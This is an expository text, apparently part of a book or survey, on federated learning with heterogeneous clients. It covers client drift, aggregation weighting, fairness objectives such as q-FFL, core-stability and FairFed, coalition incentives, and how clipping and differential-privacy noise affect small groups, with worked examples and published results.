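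For simple quadratic losses, Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, worked out where training ends up. They showed that several local steps are equivalent to ordinary training on a different loss, which they call a surrogate. With one parameter, let a_i be the curvature of client i's loss, a measure of how sharply the loss rises away from its lowest point. In the true objective, the client's pull is proportional to its data share times a_i. After K local steps with a small learning rate γ, the surrogate replaces a_i with

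[1 − (1 − γa_i)^K] / γ.

As K grows, this approaches 1/γ for every client, and differences in curvature stop affecting the result. Suppose one client has 80% of the data, a curvature of 1 and an optimum at 1, while another has 20%, a curvature of 4 and an optimum at 0. The pooled optimum is 0.5, but with very long local training the result approaches 0.8, because the smaller client's steeper loss no longer gives it extra weight. In the earlier case of clients with 900 and 100 examples, averaging their separate optima gave the pooled answer of 0.9 because both losses had the same curvature.

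Charles and Konečný regard drift more as a trade-off than a failure, since the surrogate is usually easier to minimise and training finishes in fewer rounds. That view is reasonable for a keyboard model whose users mostly agree. When clients disagree about values, the faster training may produce a model that serves one community worse.

### FedProx

One way to limit drift is to discourage clients from moving far from the model they received. FedProx, a method that Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, introduced, does this by adding a penalty to each client's loss. In round t, client k minimises

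F_k(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w_t‖²,

where F_k is its ordinary loss, w_t is the shared model and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting μ to zero removes the penalty.

In the two-community example, when clients train until their models stop changing, the shared model settles at 0.81 without the penalty, at 0.79 with μ = 0.1 and just above 0.76 with μ = 1. A stronger penalty brings the result closer to the pooled compromise but slows progress in each round, so training can take more rounds.

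According to the paper's abstract, FedProx raised test accuracy by 22 percentage points on average in highly heterogeneous settings. This figure comes from simulations in which 90% of the chosen devices were too slow to finish their local training. Federated averaging discarded those devices' work, while FedProx used whatever they had completed. The gain therefore reflects both the penalty and the inclusion of the slow devices' work.

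The tests without slow devices show the penalty's effect more clearly. On artificial datasets, federated averaging reduced the training loss less reliably as the clients' data became more different, and the penalty made training steadier. When the clients' data were alike, the penalty could slow training. The best value of μ ranged from 0.001 to 1 across five datasets, so a coordinator has to tune it for each project.

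Even a well-tuned penalty may not restore the pooled optimum exactly. *Linear Convergence in Federated Learning* (2021) proves that FedProx, too, minimises a surrogate whose lowest point can differ from that of the true objective.

### SCAFFOLD

Karimireddy and colleagues correct the direction of each local step instead of limiting its distance. In their method, SCAFFOLD, client i keeps a correction term c_i, an estimate of its own recent gradient, and the coordinator keeps c, the average of these terms across clients. The client's local step is

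y_i ← y_i − η(g_i(y_i) − c_i + c),

where y_i is its current model, g_i its gradient and η the learning rate. The correction removes the client's usual pull and puts the federation's average pull in its place. After K steps from the shared model x, the client updates its term:

c_i ← c_i − c + (x − y_i)/(Kη).

At q = 0.76 in the two-community example, A's term is −0.14, B's is +0.56 and their weighted average is zero. B's corrected gradient is 0.56 − 0.56 + 0 = 0, and A's is also zero, so neither model changes, however many local steps the clients take. B's model still gives yes a probability of 76%, even though 80% of the answers B trains on are no.

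SCAFFOLD therefore removes drift by cancelling the pull that makes B different. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025), a later analysis, describes the ideal correction as one that makes all clients converge towards the same optimum. B benefits from SCAFFOLD because its excess loss is 0.70 nats, compared with 0.89 after long uncorrected training. But the correction only restores B's 20% share in a compromise, and the model represents neither community's view.

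The method works well for its intended purpose. Karimireddy and colleagues divided images of handwritten characters among 100 clients and counted the rounds a simple classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy. In one version, they sorted all the images by character, so that clients held very different images. In another, they spread 10% of the images evenly across clients before sorting the rest.

| Passes through local data per round | FedAvg, all sorted | SCAFFOLD, all sorted | FedAvg, 10% mixed | SCAFFOLD, 10% mixed |
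|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 77 | 74 | 62 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 | 34 | 20 |
| 10 | 711 | 286 | 25 | 16 |
| 20 | over 1,000 | 266 | 18 | 11 |

Training with a single step per round took 317 rounds on the sorted images and 365 on the partly mixed ones. On fully sorted data, long local training made federated averaging slower than the one-step method it was meant to improve on, while SCAFFOLD was faster than both. Mixing a tenth of the images made far more difference to federated averaging than the choice of algorithm did. FedProx did not reach the target within 1,000 rounds in any test on sorted data, although the researchers fixed μ at 1 and acknowledged that tuning it could have helped. With a small neural network, final accuracy on sorted data was only modestly higher for SCAFFOLD (80.1%) than for federated averaging (78.7%).

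In this experiment, the labels for each character were consistent across all 100 clients, but how often each character appeared varied from client to client. The results therefore don't show how averaging handles concept shift.

SCAFFOLD also requires each client to send a correction term as well as a model update, and to store its own term between rounds. A hospital can do that easily, but a phone that takes part only once has no earlier term to use.

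### What skewed labels cost early models

The first careful measurements of heterogeneity also used clients whose labels did not conflict. In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) divided three datasets among ten clients and compared federated averaging with central training. The two methods performed about equally well when each client held a random mixture. When the data were sorted by class, the largest losses in accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows:

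| Dataset | Two classes per client | One class per client |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.4 | 11.3 |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 15.6 | 51.3 |
| Ten spoken words | 15.1 | 54.5 |

The central model learned from the same labelled examples, so these losses came entirely from how federated training handled them. Better optimisation could in principle recover all the lost accuracy, unlike in the two-community case, where the pooled model has the problem too. A large drop in accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much clients disagree, and a method that repairs the drop may not help the model reflect a minority view.

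Zhao and colleagues measured skew by adding up the absolute differences between a client's label shares and those of the whole population. With ten equally common classes, a client that holds only one class has the maximum skew, 1.8. Accuracy on the photographs fell slowly at first, from 81.0% with no skew to 78.2% at 1.08, then sharply to 44.0% at 1.8. Giving every client a small common set of examples, equal to 5% of the data, recovered about 30 percentage points of accuracy. This remedy suits these photographs better than private medical ratings, because somebody has to collect and distribute the common set.

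More recent work shows a similar pattern for models trained from scratch. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (Jimenez G., 2025) benchmarks five methods. Performance suffered most when clients' data differed in label frequencies or across place and time, and it dropped markedly once the skew passed certain levels. The score of Brännvall's federated averaging model on photographs fell from 73.5% to 17.2% as the number of client groups with separate classes rose from two to ten.

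### Pretrained models and adapters

Those figures are a poor guide to the language models that communities might now want to adjust. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks, mostly from random parameters, whereas a federation that fine-tunes a chatbot starts from a pretrained model. *Where to Begin?* (2022) reports that starting from a pretrained model greatly narrowed the performance gap between evenly mixed and skewed data, and made the results of competing federated algorithms more alike. In *FedYolo* (2023), larger pretrained models were less affected by differences between local datasets than smaller ones.

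*Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg* (2025) proves that the effect of heterogeneity shrinks as a network's layers grow wider. At infinite width, the clients' models and the shared one all behave like linear models, which are easier to average. A very wide network should therefore come closer to the result of pooled training, which is still 0.76 for A and B.

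Skew can still reduce performance, by an amount that depends on which parameters the clients train. *Federated Customization of Large Models* (2026) compares three methods on two tasks that turn data into text. In one task, clients' data favoured either Italian or French restaurants, and raising the favoured cuisine's share from 40% to 80% reduced performance by about 3% with every method. In the other, clients drew on different source datasets, and the same increase in skew reduced performance by 0.6% with prefix-tuning, which trains a short series of vectors that steer a fixed model, and by 12% with the most sensitive method. At the highest level of skew, replacing federated averaging with FedProx improved performance by 1.5% to 2%, far less than the 22 points in the original FedProx paper.

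LoRA adapters add another problem, because many systems average each adapter's two thin matrices, B and A, separately before multiplying them. The result generally differs from the average of the clients' changes, each of which is the product of that client's own B and A. For example, using single numbers in place of matrices, a client with B = 2 and A = 3 has a change of 6, and a client with B = 4 and A = 1 has a change of 4. The average change is 5, but the coordinator gets 3 × 2 = 6, because the multiplication also pairs each client's B with the other client's A. *Dysco* (2026) identifies these cross-client terms as one way heterogeneity destabilises federated LoRA.

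Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, also found that LoRA can do substantially worse than training all the parameters when clients' data differ. They trace the gap to two mismatches. Clients search for improvements within a narrow set of possible changes, while the coordinator combines the results in the full space of parameters. Clients also use optimisers that adapt their step sizes to past gradients, and drift grows from round to round unless the coordinator synchronises the optimisers' records of those gradients. LoRA adapters make it affordable for a small organisation to join a federation, but they can also make the shared model more sensitive to differences between members.

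In *CF-LoRA* (2026), ordinary federated LoRA averaged 78.37% on a set of language-understanding tests when the clients' label frequencies were highly uneven, while a method that grouped similar clients before combining their adapters averaged 93.94%. However, the tests have only two or three possible labels, so some clients may hold examples of only one or two. If nearly all of a group's examples have the same label, its model can score well by giving that label almost every time. The difference therefore probably overstates how much grouping would help communities that each hold a full range of opinions.

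None of these adapter experiments tested clients that rank the same two replies in opposite orders. Jiang and colleagues propose an objective for federated preference training that weights each client's loss by its number of comparisons, just as federated averaging weights clients by their number of examples. For one prompt with two replies, the calculation is the same as in the two-community example, with "prefers the first reply" in place of "yes". If A and B split as before, a federation with no drift and perfectly merged adapters would learn that people prefer the first reply 76% of the time, although 80% of B's members prefer the second.

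## Who takes part and how much each group counts

In the two-community example, the shared model settled at 76% yes because community A supplied 80% of the answers. In a real federation, that share depends on which clients manage to take part. The result also depends on the aggregation rule, the formula the coordinator uses to combine their updates.

### Which phones get to train

Federated averaging assumes that every device is equally likely to join a round and finish it. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system for phones, acknowledges that this was untrue in practice. Phones trained only while charging and on an unmetered network, usually Wi-Fi, which most people in some countries rarely have access to. Google also limited the software to phones with recent versions of Android and at least 2 gigabytes of memory. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated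 Learning* calls such effects system-induced bias and distinguishes them from differences in who owns a phone and how they use it. The two can reinforce each other, since someone who cannot afford a newer phone may also have no broadband at home.

Even among phones that qualify, participation is very uneven. *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (2020) found, in simulations based on smartphone data, that the most active 30% of devices did 81% of the computation under realistic conditions, compared with 54% in simulations that ignored differences between devices. Whether a phone met the conditions for training at the right moment mattered more than its hardware.

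Some coordinators also exclude slow phones so that nobody has to wait for them. *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026) tested this with a model that predicts where a person will go next. Leaving out the lowest tier of devices reduced fairness between tiers by 16.23% but hardly changed accuracy, so a coordinator who checked only average accuracy would miss the loss of fairness. Excluding a type of phone can also exclude the kind of data it records. *HeteroSwitch* (Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2024) showed that phones from different makers and price ranges record different data, and that this made federated models less accurate and less fair.

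### Google's Japanese keyboard

Daly and colleagues measured how many phones contributed to a Japanese language model for Gboard. In Google's older system, which trained on the phones themselves, 35.5 million phones were available at some point over 38 days, but only 8.5 million (24%) contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but completed none. The server formed each round's group from the phones available at that moment, which favoured phones that were available often or when few others were.

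The newer system, which trains on encrypted uploads in trusted hardware, collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. Preparing an upload is much less work for a phone than training, so interruptions rarely mattered. Both systems ran for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 contributions per round, or 19.5 million in total. This averages about 2.3 contributions per participating phone in the older system and 1.1 in the newer one. The newer model therefore learned from about twice as many phones, and their contributions were more evenly spread.

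These are counts of phones, with no information about their owners' age, income, region or dialect. The newer system probably reduces the advantage of people who leave their phones charging for long periods, but the study doesn't show that any particular social group gained. Google counted a phone as available only if it was on Wi-Fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged, so even the 35.5 million leaves out anyone who never has Wi-Fi.

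The newer system also has a cut-off, because it cannot add uploads once training has started. Starting training later would include more people but leave less time to train before the decryption keys expire. Most of the available phones that sent nothing in time had no eligible data. Their owners might type very little, or mostly in another language, and better scheduling would not include them.

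### Counting examples, clients or communities

Once the coordinator has the contributions, it must decide what to count equally. Suppose community A has 40 clients with 200 answers each, and community B has 80 clients with 25 answers each. As before, 90% of A's answers and 20% of B's are yes. The same 10,000 answers give three different results:

| What has equal weight | A's weight | B's weight | Shared probability of yes | Most likely answer |
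|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer | 80% | 20% | 0.76 | Yes |
| Each client | 33% | 67% | 0.43 | No |
| Each community | 50% | 50% | 0.55 | Yes |

Federated learning can weight participants by how much data they hold, count each client equally, or count each community equally. Federated averaging normally weights by data, which gives the most influence to whoever produces the most. Counting clients equally makes sense if each client is one person, but if clients are institutions, a hospital chain could gain influence by registering every clinic separately. Counting communities equally keeps a large language group from outweighing a small one. However, someone has to decide where to draw the boundaries between communities, and members of a small community have more influence per person than members of a large one.

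Weighting clients equally also has a statistical drawback, because a client with 25 answers gives a poor estimate of what its members think. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, found that weighting devices equally tended to make accuracy more even across devices than their own method did on the training data, but less even on new data. They suggest that the model had overfitted to devices with very few examples.

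### Minimising the worst loss

A coordinator may not know which weights will match the people who eventually use the model. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, give the example of training that mostly reaches expensive phones, whose owners are unusually technical, for a model that a much wider population will use. They propose preparing for every possible mixture of the groups by solving

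min_w max_λ Σ_k λ_k L_k(w),

where L_k(w) is group k's average loss and the weights λ_k are non-negative and add up to one. Training becomes a game in which one side adjusts the model to reduce the loss and the other adjusts the weights to increase it. If the coordinator allows every mixture, the worst one for a given model puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The method therefore minimises the loss of the worst-served group.

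For the two communities, let s be the shared model's probability of yes. Their losses are

L_A = −0.9 ln s − 0.1 ln(1 − s)

L_B = −0.2 ln s − 0.8 ln(1 − s).

At s = 0.5, both communities have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Raising s would help A and hurt B, and lowering it would do the reverse, so s = 0.5 is the worst-case solution. The model then gives even odds on whether the family should be present, which is neither community's view. At this solution, A has 43% of the weight and B has 57%, however many answers each supplied.

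The solution would also be 0.5 if the yes-rates were 0.99 and 0.49, or any other pair on opposite sides of 0.5. If both communities leaned the same way, with rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the solution would be 0.6, the yes-rate of the more divided community. A divided community has a high loss even under a model fitted to it alone, and the worst-case objective does not distinguish this unavoidable loss from loss caused by a poorly fitted model.

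Equal losses therefore don't mean that A and B give up the same amount. At s = 0.5, A's excess loss over its own best model is 0.37 nats, and B's is 0.19. The coordinator would need s = 0.56 to equalise the excess at 0.28 nats each. Equalising excess loss seems a better target for disagreements about values, but it requires a good estimate of how well each community's own model would do.

Mohri and colleagues call their aim "good-intent fairness" and note that it cannot correct bias in the training data. If a dataset records lower salaries for women because employers discriminated against them, a model that performs equally well on everyone's records still predicts lower salaries for women.

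#### A test on Spanish keyboards

*Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (Ro, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to phones. It groups phones by region, or examples by type, because a single phone typically has only a few hundred examples, and treating each phone as its own group would make the results unreliable. Each phone sends its loss and number of examples for each group through secure aggregation, so the server can read only the totals. The server then raises the weights of groups with high losses.

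They trained Spanish keyboard models on about 141 million sentences from 1.5 million phones. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better.

| Region | Ordinary federated averaging | Training on Argentina only | Agnostic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 56.0 | 55.0 | 53.4 |
| Selected other Latin American countries | 50.5 | 62.2 | 60.6 |
| United States | 44.2 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

Argentina had the worst results under ordinary training, and the agnostic method gave it better results than training on Argentine phones alone. Ro and colleagues therefore present the experiment as a success. But it failed by the method's own objective, because the highest perplexity in any region rose from 56.0 to 60.6. The algorithm may have kept too much weight on Argentina after other regions had become worse off.

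It worked better in a simulation with handwritten characters from 500 high school students and 2,900 census writers. Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.7% for the students and fell from 86.3% to 84.9% for the census group, so the lower of the two scores improved. On posts from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, the worst group's perplexity fell only from 53.1 to 52.7, while perplexity on questions rose from 43.4 to 52.7. The gap between the groups nearly closed, mainly because the model got worse at questions.

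### Adjusting the emphasis on high losses

Li and colleagues proposed a compromise between the average and the worst case, called q-fair federated learning or q-FFL. It minimises

Σ_k [p_k / (q + 1)] F_k(w)^(q+1),

where F_k is client k's loss, p_k its ordinary weight and q a number the coordinator chooses. Differentiating this shows that each client's pull on the model is its ordinary pull multiplied by F_k^q. If q = 1, a client with twice the loss gets twice the emphasis. Setting q to zero gives the ordinary objective, and very large values approach the worst-case one.

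When A has 80% of the weight, the shared probability of yes is 0.76 at q = 0, 0.67 at q = 1 and 0.56 at q = 5, and it approaches 0.5 as q grows. The coordinator can therefore use q to choose how far to move from the data-weighted answer.

When clients' needs are compatible, q-FFL can help the worst-served clients at little cost to the others. Li and colleagues tested it on several datasets:

| Dataset | q | Average accuracy, ordinary → q-FFL | Worst 10% of devices | Best 10% of devices |
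|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 1 | 80.8% → 79.0% | 18.8% → 31.1% | 100% → 100% |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3% → 87.7% | 43.0% → 69.9% | 95.7% → 94.0% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1 | 65.1% → 66.5% | 15.9% → 23.0% | 100% → 100% |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1% → 52.1% | 39.7% → 42.1% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

The gain on the vehicle data is large, and average accuracy did not fall. The best setting ranged from 0.001 to 5, so a coordinator has to train several models and choose among them. Choosing partly means judging how much accuracy well-served clients should lose to help others. In a small test with pictures of clothing, q-FFL also did better than the agnostic method at the task that method was designed for. Accuracy on shirts, the hardest class, was 66.0% with ordinary training, 71.4% with the agnostic method and up to 74.7% with q-FFL. The q-FFL setting that reached 74.7% lowered accuracy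 on pullovers from 84.5% to 77.9%.

### Core-stable models

In *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that worst-case methods give too much influence to clients with bad data. Suppose one model gives three clients losses of 1, 1 and 1,000, and another gives them 10, 10 and 900. The second model has a lower average and maximum loss, but it makes the first two clients' losses ten times higher to reduce the third's by 10%.

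Their alternative comes from cooperative game theory. They turn each client's loss into a utility u_i by subtracting it from a fixed ceiling. A model w is core-stable if no group S of the n clients could choose another model w′ for which

(|S| / n) u_i(w′) ≥ u_i(w)

for every member of S, with a strict inequality for at least one. A smaller group needs a larger improvement before its objection counts. A single client can object only if it gets less than 1/n of its best possible utility, so a core-stable model guarantees everyone at least that share. It also leaves no way to help one client without hurting another. Their training method, CoreFed, finds such a model by maximising the product of the utilities.

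A simple measure of each community's utility is the chance that the model's answer matches that of a randomly chosen member. If the model says yes with probability s, this is 0.1 + 0.8s for A and 0.8 − 0.6s for B. The product of the two utilities is highest at s = 0.60, where A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.44. Every value of s from 0.44 to 0.67 is core-stable. The data-weighted value of 0.76 is not, because it gives B only 0.34, less than half of the 0.80 B could get from a model that always said no. Maximising the unweighted average of the two utilities would make the model always say yes, leaving B with 0.20.

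The product rule protects a small community more than an average does, without letting the worst-served group determine the result. It has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, the ceiling affects which objections succeed. In the three-client example, the first two clients can reject the second model only if 10 is close to the highest loss they could suffer. Second, the argument about bad data assumes that a persistently high loss means noise, but a community whose members sincerely disagree would show much the same loss.

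Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove that CoreFed finds a core-stable model when the loss functions are convex, as in logistic regression. For neural networks, they show only that it finds a model that is approximately core-stable compared with models that have similar parameters. In their experiments, CoreFed's models were more core-stable than those trained with federated averaging and about as accurate.

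### Equal clients, unequal groups

All these methods compare clients, or groups of clients, with one another. A model can work equally well for every client and still work worse for some of the people within each one. Suppose two hospitals both get 85% accuracy from a shared model. In each, the model is right for 90% of the men, who make up four-fifths of the patients, and for 65% of the women. A coordinator who compared only the hospitals would miss the 25-point gap between men and women.

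Client fairness and group fairness are the same when each client contains only one group. Otherwise the coordinator has to measure them separately. *Federating for Learning Group Fair Models* (2021) does so with a method that minimises the worst loss of any demographic group across the whole federation. This requires clients to have a group label for each record. A hospital usually records a patient's sex, but a keyboard may have no reliable information about its user's ethnicity or dialect.

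#### How bias can spread

Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, studied whether joining a federation makes models fairer to such groups. They treated each of the 50 American states and Puerto Rico as a client with 1,000 census records for training, and also ran a test on photographs of celebrities. Their main measure, the equalised-odds gap, compares the model's predictions between groups for people with the same true outcome, and is ideally zero. For instance, if the model predicts a high income for 80% of the men who have one but only 60% of the women who do, the gap is at least 0.20. The table gives the average gap on the clients' own data.

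| Prediction and groups compared | Each client alone | Pooled training | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Public health coverage, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Public health coverage, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
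| Age from photographs, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

For income prediction, federated training raised average accuracy from 73.8% to 78.5% but widened the gap between men and women by about a third. States whose own models were most biased tended to get a fairer model by joining, while the least biased states got a worse one. In each round, the least biased state's local training reduced the gap, but averaging cancelled the improvement. The most biased state's training increased the gap, and its influence on the other states grew over time.

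Chang and Shokri traced much of this to 104 of the model's 1,792 parameters, those that directly process a person's sex. Biased clients increased these parameters, and averaging passed the increase on to every client. Multiplying the 104 parameters by 0.1 after training cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy only from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 0.96.

This is good evidence that a few clients can change how a shared model treats people elsewhere. The evidence that federated training itself adds bias is weaker. The gap narrowed in four of the seven comparisons, and in those four the federated model was about as fair as the pooled one or slightly fairer. For income by sex, more than half of the increase in the gap also occurred with pooled training. The simple repair depends on sex being an explicit input. A language model can infer sex, class or ethnicity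 from many details of a text, so no small set of parameters would be as easy to find.

#### FairFed and later replies

Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, try to prevent such bias by changing the clients' weights during training. Each client first corrects for bias in its own data, for example by giving more weight to under-represented combinations of group and outcome. It then measures the shared model's fairness on its own records, F_k, and compares it with the figure for the whole federation, F. If Δ_k = |F − F_k|, the client's weight before rescaling changes by

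−β(Δ_k − average Δ),

where β controls the size of the adjustment. Secure aggregation hides each client's figures from the server.

The measure here is the rate at which the model correctly gives the disadvantaged group a favourable prediction, minus the same rate for the other group. When men and women in Adult, a standard income dataset, were very unevenly divided among clients, FairFed changed this difference from −0.174 to −0.017, and accuracy fell from 83.5% to 83.0%. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the best version changed the difference from −0.065 to 0.037, and accuracy fell from 67.4% to 66.1%.

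The gain was smaller with 1.66 million census records divided by state. The difference in income predictions between white and non-white people shrank from −0.062 to −0.050. When each state corrected only its own data, the difference grew slightly, to −0.066, probably because the states' populations differ so much. White people make up 26% of Hawaii's records and 96% of Vermont's.

In a study of nurses and nursing assistants at a Los Angeles hospital, FairFed changed the difference between women and men from −0.199 to 0.004, but this is not much of an achievement because the model was so weak. It used data from wearable sensors to predict whether someone would have a stressful day. Its accuracy was only 55.6%, and always predicting a less stressful day would have been right about 53% of the time.

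The weighting rule can also shift weight from a fairer client to a more biased one. Suppose the federation's overall difference is −0.10. A client where the model treats both groups equally has Δ = 0.10, and a client with a difference of −0.12 has Δ = 0.02. If these are the only two clients, the first loses weight and the second gains it. Ezzeldin and colleagues rely on the local corrections to improve the federation as a whole, so the rule may still work on average. But it gives more weight to typical clients, which is a poor principle for a federation meant to learn from unusual communities.

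Newer methods include *FedFACT* (2025), which is designed to give provable, adjustable control over group fairness, and *pFedFair* (2025), which addresses the trade-off between group fairness and accuracy when clients' data differ. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) covers many others, including several that combine group fairness with differential privacy.

### When a client gains by joining

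The discussion so far has assumed that clients have no choice about taking part. *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) analyses what happens when they can join, stay out or form a smaller federation. In its simplest model, each client wants to estimate its own number, such as the average effect of a procedure on its patients. Let n_j be the number of examples client j holds, μ_e the average variance of the noise in the examples, and σ² the variance of the true numbers across clients.

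A client working alone has an expected squared error of μ_e/n_j. If it joins a group with N examples in total, and the coordinator weights clients by their data, its expected error is

μ_e/N + σ² [(N − n_j)² + Σ_{i≠j} n_i²] / N².

The first term falls as the group gains examples. The second is the cost of mixing in the numbers of clients that differ from it. With μ_e = 10 and σ² = 1, three clients a, b and c have these errors:

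| Examples held by a, b, c | All separate | a and b together, c alone | All together | Stable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 | All together |
| 5, 5, 25 | 2, 2, 0.4 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.4 | 1.55, 1.55, 0.41 | a and b together |
| 25, 25, 25 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | All separate |

When one of three clients is much larger than the others, the two small clients do best by forming their own federation, because the large client would dominate a shared model. The large client would do best by joining with just one small client, which would reduce its error from 0.40 to 0.39. But that small client would then have an error of 1.72, and would do better with the other small one.

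For clients of equal size, the threshold is μ_e/σ², here 10 examples. Clients with fewer should all train one model together, and those with more should train alone. This fits the Brazilian hospital study, in which the smallest hospital gained most from the shared neural network and the two largest did slightly better without it. The threshold falls as clients' true answers become more varied. If σ² were 4 instead of 1, it would be 2.5 examples. Communities with very different values therefore have less reason to share one model than hospitals studying the same disease.

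Letting clients adjust the shared model makes federation more attractive. Donahue and Kleinberg consider three clients with 30 examples each and one with 300. If each client can blend the shared model with its own, everyone does better in the full federation than alone, but the three small clients do better still as a group without the large one, with an error of 0.278 instead of 0.280. If each client can choose separate weights for every other client's model, the small clients' error in the full federation falls to 0.269 and no client has a reason to leave.

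Donahue and Kleinberg also use the term core-stable, but they count a departing group's full benefit, while Ray Chaudhury and colleagues scale it down by the group's size. The compromise at s = 0.60 is core-stable only by the scaled definition, because leaving would raise A's utility from 0.58 to 0.90 and B's from 0.44 to 0.80. With 2,000 answers, B can already estimate its yes-rate to within about one percentage point, so it gains nothing on this question from a shared model.

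B might still stay because the shared model may be much better at language or medicine than anything B could train alone. Donahue and Kleinberg's analysis leaves out this benefit, since its clients care only about their error on a single task. A community's bargaining power depends on whether it has a workable alternative, such as a federation with similar communities. The owner of a single phone has almost no bargaining power, because one person's messages are too few to train a good keyboard model and the coordinator would hardly notice if that person left.

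## How clipping, noise and outlier filters treat unusual groups

Even when a coordinator chooses weights that give a small community a fair share of influence, its safeguards can reduce that share. Clipping and noise protect individuals' privacy, and outlier filters protect the model from malicious or faulty clients. These safeguards all limit how far an unusual update can move the shared model, whether it comes from an attacker, a faulty client or a community whose data is really different.

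### A small group's signal under clipping and noise

Suppose 95 of 100 clients belong to a group that the model already serves well, so each sends a short update of length 1. The other five belong to a group that it serves badly, and each sends an update of length 10 in a direction different from the first group's. The plain average moves the model by 0.95 in the first group's direction and 0.50 in the second's.

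If the coordinator clips every update to length 1, the minority's signal falls to 0.05. With a noise multiplier of 5, about that of Google's newer keyboard model, the noise in each direction is 5/100, or 0.05. The minority's signal is then the same size as the noise, while the majority's is 19 times as large.

Raising the clipping limit to 10 would restore the minority's signal to 0.50. But the noise is proportional to the limit, so it would also rise to 0.50. The minority's signal would be no clearer than before, and the majority's would be only about twice the noise. More members or weaker privacy would make the minority's signal clearer. More rounds would also help, because the noise partly cancels over time, but each round uses more of the privacy budget.

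### Evidence of unequal accuracy loss

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) was among the first papers to show this effect. In its clearest test, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov centrally trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, using only 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Adding differential privacy with an ε of 6.23 reduced the share of 8s the model recognised from 97% to 77%, and the share of 2s from 99% to 98%.

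Clipping and noise together caused the loss, since accuracy on the 8s was 93% with either one alone. The gradients from this rare digit were large enough to stand out from the noise until clipping reduced them to about the size of the noise. With only 50 images of the 8, the model could not learn the digit at all at an ε below 10.

The same pattern appeared with people's data. A model that classified faces by gender was trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and adding privacy protection reduced its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. A model that judged the sentiment of tweets, trained on 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, also lost more accuracy on the African-American English tweets. The tweet test was rather artificial, because the researchers made the task easier by adding a telltale emoji to most tweets.

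Their federated test used posts by 80,000 Reddit users. Compared with the ordinary model, the private model was much better for people with very small vocabularies, worse for those with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, and about equal for those with larger ones. It tended to predict the most popular words. Someone who writes only common words sends a small update similar to many others, while more varied writing produces a larger update, which clipping shrinks. But the noise multiplier works out to only about 0.01, so this test shows little about a federation with strong privacy.

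Later work shows that small groups do not always lose the most accuracy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that privacy protection lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on well-represented image classes and by 68 on an under-represented one. But on the Adult income data and a Dutch dataset, the minority did not always lose more. The result also depended on the model and on how complex each group's data were.

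*Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) reports that groups with worse accuracy generally had weaker privacy too. In one photo dataset, the average ε (higher means weaker privacy) was 44.2% higher for cats, the class with the worst accuracy, than for cars, the class with the best.

*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest counter-evidence. They took a model pretrained on 14 million public images and fine-tuned it centrally on chest X-rays. On a dataset of 377,000 X-rays, the AUC was 0.795 at an ε of 8 and 0.811 without privacy protection. Gaps between groups defined by age, sex and race were no larger overall in the private model, although the comparison varied more for small groups. A federation that fine-tunes a pretrained chatbot would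 also benefit from pretraining, but it might have only a few hundred ratings from each community.

#### Current federated results

Small datasets remain a serious problem. In *HIV-PrivFed*, Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict HIV status from survey data on 4,716 men who have sex with men in 13 European cities, treating each city as a client. At ε values from 22 to 224, which give no meaningful protection, the private model's AUC was between 0.629 and 0.650. It fell to 0.553 at an ε of 8 and 0.524 at an ε of 4, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The smallest city determined the overall privacy guarantee because privacy loss depends partly on the share of a client's records used in each training step. Results for individual cities were too uncertain to show which lost most.

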